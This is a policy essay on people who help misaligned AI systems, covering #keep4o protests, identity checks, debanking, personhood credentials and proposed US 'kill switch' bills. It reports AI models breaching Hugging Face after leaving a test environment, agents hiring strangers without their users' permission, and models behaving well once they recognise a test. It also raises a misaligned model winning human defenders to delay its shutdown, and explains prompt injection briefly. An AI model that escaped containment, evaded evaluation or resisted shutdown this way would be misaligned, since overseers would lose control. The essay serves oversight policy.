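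Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, stayed high for a while and then gradually declined. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Retiring the model seems to have strengthened people's attachment at first. The later decline in posts may not mean that users became calmer, because some may have stopped using the hashtag and gone elsewhere. The data also end less than seven weeks after the retirement.

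The way a company withdraws a model may affect how users react. Among posts about the first removal, Lai found demands about users' rights in 52 per cent of those that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", compared with about 15 per cent of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, and people who were already angry may have been more likely both to use them and to demand rights. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, or ways to carry parts of the relationship to another model.

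Two weeks' notice did not prevent the larger protest in February and probably gave people time to organise it. They also had reason to think protest would work, since it had brought the model back in August. A company that restores a withdrawn model and then withdraws it again may therefore face a larger protest the second time.

This matters for misaligned AI because the August campaigners got what they wanted lawfully. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Nothing in these studies suggests that GPT-4o set out to win defenders. A misaligned system that did so might delay its shutdown without anyone committing a crime, and counter-radicalization programmes should not try to stop people from signing petitions.

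### Moral views and conduct

The strongest objection to such programmes is that they could treat a reasonable moral view as a warning sign. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have interests that matter, and people who think they could may be right. Of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 29 per cent appealed to users' rights and 25 per cent to ethics or the public good. Referring people who make such arguments to a panel that includes the police would discourage legitimate criticism of AI companies. It might also convince some of them that the AI was right to say nobody else would understand.

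Defenders can reply that a referral should depend on what people do. Offering to hide an AI from a shutdown order would be enough for a referral, but thinking that an AI deserves freedom would not. This would also waste less effort. If 10,000 people hold that view and ten of them would break the law for it, a scheme based on belief would refer 999 harmless people for each person who would break the law.

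If intervention waits until someone visibly acts, it may come too late. Chail could lawfully buy his crossbow and rope ladder, and he hid his plans from his family. An engineer who copies a model out of a data centre may do nothing suspicious until the day of the theft, when it is already a matter for the police.

Voluntary help could fill part of the gap. A phone line for worried users and relatives would need no referral, so its staff would not have to decide whose opinions are dangerous. They would also not have to argue about whether AI systems have rights. If a caller wanted to protect his AI companion, they could accept that aim and check whether the companion was really in danger. They could then tell him how to ask the developer to archive it, before he resorted to renting a server in secret.

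## What do the checks cost in privacy and access to services?

Most measures aimed at people who help misaligned AI systems work by identifying people, and almost everyone they identify has nothing to do with such a system. A phone line is an exception because it can help a worried caller without learning their name. Some people can't pass identity checks because they have no documents. Others lose an account because a bank thinks customers like them are too risky, or have their passport photos stolen from a company that stored them. People with good reasons to speak or work anonymously may have to give their names or stop.

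### People who cannot prove who they are

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. About 41 per cent of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so they would also fail any check that sends a code to a phone.

Even more people have no bank account. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) reports that 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, although about 900 million of them have a mobile phone. Some adults without an account lack the documents to open one, but many have too little money to need one.

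In the United States, 6 per cent of adults had no bank account in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026). The share was 21 per cent among people with family incomes below $25,000 and 1 per cent among those with $100,000 or more. It was about four times as high among Black and Hispanic adults as among white adults. *Who remains unbanked in the United States and why* (2025) adds that people without digital access and immigrants without citizenship are significantly more likely to have no account.

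In 2024, 0.9 million UK adults had no bank account, down from 1.1 million in 2022, according to *More people have bank accounts* by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks. The nine largest banks must offer a basic account, without fees or an overdraft, to people who can't get an ordinary one, and may refuse only for a few reasons. Even so, 10 per cent of the adults who remembered applying for a basic account in the two years to May 2024 said a bank had refused them. These applicants were 2.4 per cent of all adults, so about one adult in 400 reported a refusal.

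Some of these refusals are avoidable. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that some banks did not tell applicants who lacked the usual documents that they could use others. Charities also told the regulator that banks had turned away some people with learning disabilities because they assumed these applicants needed someone with power of attorney.

If cloud companies and gig platforms copied the banks' checks, they would shut out many of the same people. Some would then use someone else's account, such as a friend's, as the workers who rent Outlier accounts already do. A platform can't easily tell these people from fronts. An earlier FCA review, *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), warned that losing an account may push people towards informal and possibly illegal services. The Federal Reserve's survey found that 6 per cent of adults without a bank account had used cryptocurrency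 for payments or transfers, compared with 2 per cent of those with one.

### Accounts closed for whole groups

Banks sometimes stop serving a whole category of customers without examining the risk each one poses. Regulators call this de-risking. The US Treasury studied it at the request of Congress and concluded that the main reason was profit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023). Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from a small customer, and the closer monitoring that a risky category requires costs $150. The bank saves money by dropping everyone in that category, even if none of them has done anything wrong. (Both amounts are assumed.)

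The Treasury found that the problem was worst for small firms that send money abroad, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that make few transactions with American ones. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* gives the example of Somali-American money transmitters, which nearly all banks refused to serve. Each bank may have had a defensible reason, but together they left these firms without adequate banking. Much of the harm falls on families abroad who are waiting for the money.

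Other countries have the same difficulty. Rosenberg (2023), then a senior Treasury official, discussed the American findings with finance ministries from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the UK. Britain's FCA collected figures from 34 firms for the year to June 2023. The middle half of these firms closed between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent of personal accounts and between 1 and 6.9 per cent of business accounts. Many of the closed accounts were dormant, so closing them hurt nobody. The other common reason for closure was concern about financial crime, which the FCA found, on looking further, could mean a general worry about a type of customer or about the cost of checking them.

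A bank trying to avoid helpers of rogue AI could do the same to small companies that let AI agents make payments, or to freelancers whom strangers pay in stablecoins, even though nearly all of these companies and freelancers would be honest.

Some countries limit account closures. France gives residents a right to an account, and Belgium extends that right to businesses. Since 28 April 2026, British banks have had to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, according to Linklaters' *New rules to protect against de-banking*. A right to an account need not help a rogue AI, because the bank can still monitor the customer. Investigators can see where the money goes if Tom, the web designer who fronts for an AI, keeps an account with low spending limits. He may move to a payment firm that monitors him less closely if his bank drops him without explanation.

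### Did American banks drop customers over politics?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, reviewed nine of them under an executive order from President Trump. It announced preliminary findings in December 2025 (OCC, 2025) and released the full report in October 2026. The report concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that may have led them to refuse or restrict customers over their beliefs or lawful business (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The industries affected included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

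*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of American politics. PNC refused credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and bank employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

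The OCC could not determine how common this was, even after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints, and not every case showed that politics caused the refusal. Banks point out that the law requires them to vet customers for financial crime. The OCC accepts that this can justify a refusal but warns that banks can also use it as a pretext. Trump has a personal stake in the argument, since he sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies.

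The British regulator found no evidence of accounts closed over lawful political views, but it relied partly on records with little detail, in which firms often gave the reason as "other". Its finding is compatible with that of the American report, which shows, with named cases, that staff can use a vague standard such as "reputation risk" against customers they dislike. A bank told to look for "people sympathetic to AI" might drop a charity that campaigns for AI rights, which would punish a moral view, as a badly designed counter-radicalization scheme could. It would be safer to tell banks to look for specific acts, such as opening an account for an undisclosed client.

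### When the check is wrong

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. The app asked him for selfies, which software compared with the photo on his account. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform and told him it had found "continued mismatches" between his photos. He brought a claim for race discrimination, with support from Britain's equality regulator and a couriers' union.

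Uber settled with him in 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software had failed or discriminated. By then he was working on the platform again. Uber said that people review the results of its face checks and that automated face verification was not the reason he lost access. But the equality regulator was concerned that he had no clear way to challenge the process, which would have been a problem even if Uber's account was right.

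Even rare errors can affect many people. If a platform checks 100,000 couriers once a day and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it locks out 100 honest couriers every day. These figures are also assumed. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that error rates differed between demographic groups for most face recognition software it tested, though wrongful rejections varied much less than false matches.

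A wrongful rejection costs the courier a day's income or more. The platform loses little because someone else delivers the food, so it has a weak incentive to fix the fault quickly. Requiring the platform to have a person recheck the rejection within the hour, and to pay the courier for lost time if the software was wrong, would strengthen that incentive.

### What happens to the documents

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into a customer service contractor's systems. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed. Many of these users had sent in the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so an identity check had put the documents at risk.

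Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a similar loss a few months earlier. Criminals bribed support workers abroad to copy data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Coinbase had to collect these documents under money laundering rules. The workers already had access to the data, so better defences against hackers would not have been enough.

People can't change their date of birth or their face after a leak, as they could a password. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of companies that hold a copy of someone's passport. If 20 independent companies have a copy of Nadia's, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). If every gig platform and cloud company collected passports, 20 would be a modest number for someone who works online.

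Leaks also help anyone who wants to pass as somebody else, including a rogue AI. A real passport scan with a matching selfie is much more useful for opening a false account than an invented name. A cloud company could reduce this danger by keeping only the result of a check done by a specialist, although a specialist that serves hundreds of companies is also an attractive target. Banks have less freedom because money laundering rules require them to keep customer records for years.

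### Proving that you are a person without giving your name

Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out how this could work online. Researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities helped write the paper.

An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The applicant's phone then stores a secret key that the issuer has approved. When he joins a website, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also sends a code that is unique to him on that site. If he tries to open a second account there, the site receives the same code. Another site gets a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to link his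 accounts, even if they compare records. The issuer doesn't learn where he uses the credential.

This would remove much of the danger from leaks, since the websites would not hold copies of passports. It would also stop one AI system from opening thousands of accounts on a site by inventing people. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the issuers could become very powerful, that some people would struggle to get a credential, and that people might speak less freely if they didn't trust the promise of anonymity. The privacy researcher Chris Gilliard objected more broadly in the Washington Post that such schemes leave the public to adapt to a problem that AI companies created, when the companies could release safer products.

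The largest deployment is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb to prevent anyone from registering twice, and by 2025 it had verified more than ten million people. In many countries it gave people cryptocurrency for signing up. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. EU law requires European governments to offer an alternative, digital identity wallets, by the end of 2026. The wallets are meant to let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without showing a whole document.

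None of these systems can tell whether the person who earned a credential is the one making the decisions. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied Idena, a network whose members proved they were human by all solving puzzles at the same time. The members were real and unique, but organisers paid many of them to solve the puzzles and kept control of their accounts.

Tom could do the same for an AI by proving that he is human and then handing over his phone or login. Regular repeat checks would force the AI to keep him involved, which would at least give him more chances to change his mind. But because the privacy protection gives each cloud company a different code for Tom, a company won't recognise him if another has banned him. If 40 companies accept the credential, he could open 40 accounts. An AI that needs ten new accounts a month might then need only one new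 front, whereas a named check with shared records could force it to find ten.

### The case for anonymity

People who want to publish independently online need a server, so a law that requires identification to rent one would tie every independent website to a named customer. The current government could demand those names, and so could a later one that customers did not foresee when they signed up. Anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation, which is partly why the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous election leaflets in 1995.

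The people who most need anonymity can't safely ask for an exemption, because asking would identify them. An employee preparing to expose her company, a journalist in exile or a woman hiding from a violent husband would have to trust every company that holds her records, its contractors and their staff. Coinbase's customers couldn't have known that support workers would take bribes. A freelancer who writes about her own government may also need to keep her name off a gig platform. Nobody records the loss when these people decide not to publish or take a job, so officials are likely to underestimate it.

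Critics can also argue that this sacrifice would achieve very little, because a person who fronts for an AI, like Tom, passes the check and the AI stays hidden.

From 2007 South Korea had a similar rule, which required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. It found no clear sign that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule covered comments rather than computing power, but rogue AI systems and their fronts could also move abroad, probably more easily than people who post in Korean.

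### Would limited checks avoid most of the harm?

Supporters of identity checks can reply that few of these people need much computing power. A whistleblower's website runs on a fraction of one ordinary server, while one copy of the 5-terabyte model described earlier needs 64 advanced chips. Governments could therefore limit the checks according to the size of a purchase, what it makes possible, or how the customer behaves. The FCA already tells British banks to act in proportion to the risks they identify and not to treat every customer alike.

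The table uses assumed figures to test this reply. Ten million customers rent cloud computing in a year, and 10,000 of them make large purchases. Of 100 helpers who rent computers for rogue AI systems, 20 make large purchases. Each check stops 30 per cent of the helpers it covers and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the honest customers it covers. In the last column, the company also checks small accounts with suspicious activity, such as running the same software as accounts it has just closed. This picks out half of the other 80 helpers and one in 1,000 honest customers.

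| | Every customer | Large purchases only | Large purchases and suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 10 million | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| Honest customers refused | about 100,000 | about 100 | about 200 |
| Helpers checked | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Helpers stopped | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Honest customers refused for each helper stopped | about 3,300 | 17 | 11 |

The universal check stops five times as many helpers as the check on large purchases, but it refuses 1,000 times as many honest customers. It also creates 10 million records that someone could steal or demand. The check on large purchases could also be more thorough. Spending ten minutes on each of 10 million customers would take about 1.7 million hours, while spending five hours on each of 10,000 would take 50,000 hours. If the extra time doubled the share of helpers stopped, the company would stop 12 of the 20.

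The main weakness of this approach is the 80 helpers who make small purchases. One is the man who rents a server for his companion chatbot, who probably does little harm. Others could be fronts for a small model that is good at breaking into computers, and these may be the helpers who matter most.

A large buyer could also divide an order among several fronts to stay below the threshold. This is easier with many small copies than with one large model, because the 64 chips that run a single copy have to exchange data constantly, and spreading them across different companies would make the copy very slow. If half of the large orders in the example moved below the threshold, the limited check would stop three helpers instead of six.

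Checking suspicious accounts as well as large purchases gives the best results in the table, but those results depend on the most optimistic assumption, that a cloud company can pick out half of these helpers while flagging so few honest customers. No cloud company has shown that it can do this. If a company picked out only one in ten, the combined check would stop about eight helpers in total, two more than the check on large purchases alone, and would still refuse about 200 honest customers.

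## Does treating these cases as misuse bring better tools?

Officials who call a case misuse look for a person to ban, arrest or prosecute, while those who call it misalignment look for a faulty AI system to stop and repair. When someone helps a misaligned AI system, the case involves both, so officials who choose only one label may leave useful tools unused.

### Where the labels come from

By 2019, writers on AI risk commonly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, which would include misalignment.

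Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the labels "misuse" and "accident" both direct attention to the last step before the harm. People who think about misuse try to change one malicious person's motives or access, and people who think about accidents want a more careful engineer. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives that lead people to take risks. For example, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 although it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. A structural explanation of how a rogue AI hires couriers might similarly include gig platforms that attract customers by not vetting them.

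The word "accident" can also suggest that nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on misuse and misalignment, disagreed in a comment on the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse.

Newer classifications keep a similar division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, treats loss of control as a malfunction and malicious use as a separate category. But its chapter on loss of control discusses people who might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, or remove an AI's restrictions because they have become attached to it. The report therefore covers these helpers under malfunctions, even though they act knowingly.

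The same chapter explains that besides ability and a tendency to misbehave, an AI needs access and permissions, such as being able to make payments or open accounts. A helper can supply these when a cautious developer has withheld them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can sign, lists four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that the code, a California law and a US Senate bill all give developers duties related to loss of control. The code places no such duties on people who help misaligned AI systems.

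One reporting rule in the code does not depend on either label. A company that signs the code must report a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The rule is the same whether an engineer copied the weights or the model copied itself, so the company does not have to determine which happened before it reports.

### What officials can do under each label

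| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The person who gave the orders or helped | The AI system, and its developer's safeguards |
| Early steps | Ban accounts and warn other companies about them | Stop the agent and cut off its internet access |
| Later steps | Police investigation, sanctions, prosecution | Testing, retraining, recall, permanent shutdown |
| Evidence | A breach of the terms of service for a ban; proof of what the person knew for most convictions | Signs that the system pursued something its developer and user did not intend |
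| Who can act | Platforms, banks, police, courts | The developer, the owner of the computers, and regulators with legal authority |

In a recall, the developer withdraws a model and asks everyone who has a copy to delete it. This works well when all the copies are on the developer's own servers and badly when anyone can download the files.

A measure aimed at particular people can end up restricting a system for everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans.

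### Two American bills aimed at systems

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

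After such an incident, the department could order the company to suspend an account, shut down the model or take another step in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's files and activity records. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

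The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could include an agent that follows a hostile customer's orders, since neither the developer nor the operator intended that goal. Officials could then order a shutdown without first proving whether a person or the AI came up with the plan.

However, the definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied. Officials could answer that the bill requires red-teaming to happen in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. This gap matters because the AI Security Institute incident also began as a test.

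Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, reports that several AI safety groups support the bill, but that the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive.

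The Stop Rogue AI Act, which focuses on finding agents, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on how organisations can list every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates it, monitor what it does, and revoke its access (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. For most other organisations the standards would be voluntary, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, and NIST would have a year to write them.

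The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what each agent does. Such a log could show whether a programmer told his AI assistant to hire a courier or the assistant decided to by itself. But an organisation can log only the agents on its own systems, so a rogue AI on a rented server would not appear in the log.

Representatives Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced this bill on 9 September 2026. Neither bill seems to have become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

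### The case for the misuse label

The strongest reason to treat these cases as misuse is that the institutions for handling misuse already exist. Police can get a search warrant today, and a bank can freeze an account within minutes. The US government would not have the shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act until Congress granted them.

These institutions also don't have to prove what an AI intended. To close an account, a bank needs to show only that the account holder gave a stranger the login. Proving intent may be very hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. If investigators rerun a suspect model to see whether it will hire a courier again, it may behave well because it recognises the test.

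Questions of intent remain, because prosecutors have to prove what a human helper knew. But courts have centuries of experience in judging this, and a person can be questioned under oath.

The threat of prosecution may also help when a copy of the AI is running on somebody else's server, where the developer can't retrain it or shut it down. Police may be able to find the person who pays for the server and persuade him to hand over the password.

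### The case against it

Misuse requires someone with a harmful aim, and many helpers have none. Treating these cases as misuse could turn Nadia, the courier who took a parcel job from an AI calling itself Sam, into a suspect when she should be a witness.

Removing a helper also leaves the fault in the AI. Suppose a million people use a model once a day, and in one session in 100,000 it starts hiring strangers without its user's permission. If the company bans the ten users affected each day, it punishes people who did nothing wrong, and the model will hire strangers in ten other users' sessions the next day. Retraining the model might fix the problem for everyone.

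The opposite mistake also does harm. If one customer had ordered his agent to hire the strangers, shutting down the model would cut off a million people because of him, and he could switch to another company's model.

Developers may have a financial reason to prefer the misuse label, because a company that can blame a customer for breaking its rules may face fewer questions about why its safeguards failed. But calling an AI "rogue" can also draw attention away from the developer. After the Hugging Face hack, the security company Truesec questioned the account of a dangerous rogue AI, because OpenAI seemed to have let its agent work on a hacking problem for several days without human supervision. Investigators should therefore examine the developer's safeguards whether a case is labeled misuse or rogue AI.

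### Three cases under both labels

The table compares Nadia with two other helpers. One is a student who rents his bank account to a stranger, asks no questions and doesn't know that the stranger is an AI. The other is a man who is devoted to an AI model and hides a copy of it on a drive after the government orders its shutdown.

| | Deceived courier | Paid front | Devotee with a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
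| Misuse tools | Ban Sam's account; interview Nadia; inspect the parcel | Close the bank account; prosecute the student | Search the man's home; seize the drive; prosecute him if an offence applies |
| Evidence for them | Nadia's messages, and signs that Sam's identity is false | For closure, a stranger's use of the account; for a conviction, proof that the student suspected a crime and avoided finding out | Grounds to think he has the copy; for a conviction, proof of what he knew |
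| Misalignment tools | Stop the agent and retrain the model | Trace the account's payments to servers and shut them down | Almost none, because the developer can't reach the drive |
| Evidence for them | Developer's records that match the messages and show the user didn't ask for the job | Payment records, and proof of what runs on the servers | Proof that the files are the banned model |
| Remaining danger | The AI hires another courier | Other fronts pay for other servers | Someone else has another copy |

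In Nadia's case, most misuse tools are useful only if police don't treat her as the culprit. Police can open the storage unit where she left the parcel, which no AI company could do. The platform can ban Sam, but this achieves little if Sam can register again under another name. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, stopping it there is much better than a ban, because that also ends the jobs it was arranging with other people.

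Closing the student's account is quick and stops his part in the scheme. Convicting him is slower and less certain, and his bank records may be more valuable than a conviction. If they show monthly payments to a cloud company, investigators can find the servers and compare what is running there with known models. If the bank closes the account before anyone copies these details, investigators could lose track of the AI, since it would soon pay from somewhere else.

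The misuse label works best for the devotee, although he might say he is protecting the AI rather than using it. A copy on an unplugged drive can't recruit a replacement for him, so seizing the drive may end the danger. But the police would need a legal basis for the search, and there seems to be no specific offence of hiding a banned AI. They could investigate a theft if he stole the files from his employer, but they might have no grounds to search if he downloaded them lawfully before the order.

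The AI Kill Switch Act would not fill this gap. It applies to large companies and exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Its list of incidents includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, so if an employee hid a copy, the company might have to report it. But the bill would fine only the company, if it broke the rules, and would not penalize the employee.

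### When nobody knows who is in charge

Investigators may have to act before they know whether a case is misuse or misalignment. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but this left it unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

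Hugging Face had good reason to call the police, since a criminal could have been directing the agent. But OpenAI was the company that could stop the agent and explain its behaviour. Asking all the large AI companies on the first day might have revealed the source sooner.

The same approach could work for Nadia. Police could send Sam's messages to the main AI companies, and each could search its records for the same text. A match would identify the account and show what its user had asked for. If no company found a match, Sam might be a human, or an AI running on private servers. Investigators could not rely on the marketplace to tell them which, since even RentAHuman has labelled requests from software as human.

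A match would not always be conclusive either. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows them. The agent acts against its user's wishes, as a misaligned agent would, but it is carrying out a malicious person's instructions. Investigators would have to check what the agent had read as well as what its user had typed.

This uncertainty is a good reason to pursue both explanations at once. Suppose each explanation takes five days to investigate, and investigators think both are equally likely. They need 7.5 days on average to reach the right answer if they investigate one after the other, but five if they investigate both together. If they are 90 per cent sure of one explanation, working in parallel saves only half a day on average, so it may not be worth the extra staff.

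The two responses can conflict. Police may want to leave an account open to watch who uses it, while a developer's safety team will want to stop the agent immediately. A developer that retrains the model and deletes the old version could also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve files and activity records would help, and companies could adopt it before any law requires it.

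For the first few days, a national cybersecurity agency would probably coordinate the investigation and settle these conflicts better than the developer or the police, because it regularly deals with attacks whose source is unknown. The developer knows the system best, but it may be at fault and should not run the investigation. Police are independent of the developer, but they are used to looking for a human suspect and may not understand the model's records. In the US, the coordinator could be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. It would need police officers for searches and arrests, and experts who can test models.

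Such an agency could not take on every strange parcel job. It could step in when an AI company finds a match in its records or when several workers report the same requester, and leave the rest to platforms and local police. It would also need the authority to settle the disagreement when police want to keep watching an AI agent and the safety team wants to stop it. If the AI agent could hurt someone or copy itself in the meantime, the agency should stop it, even if the police then lose their chance to identify a suspect.
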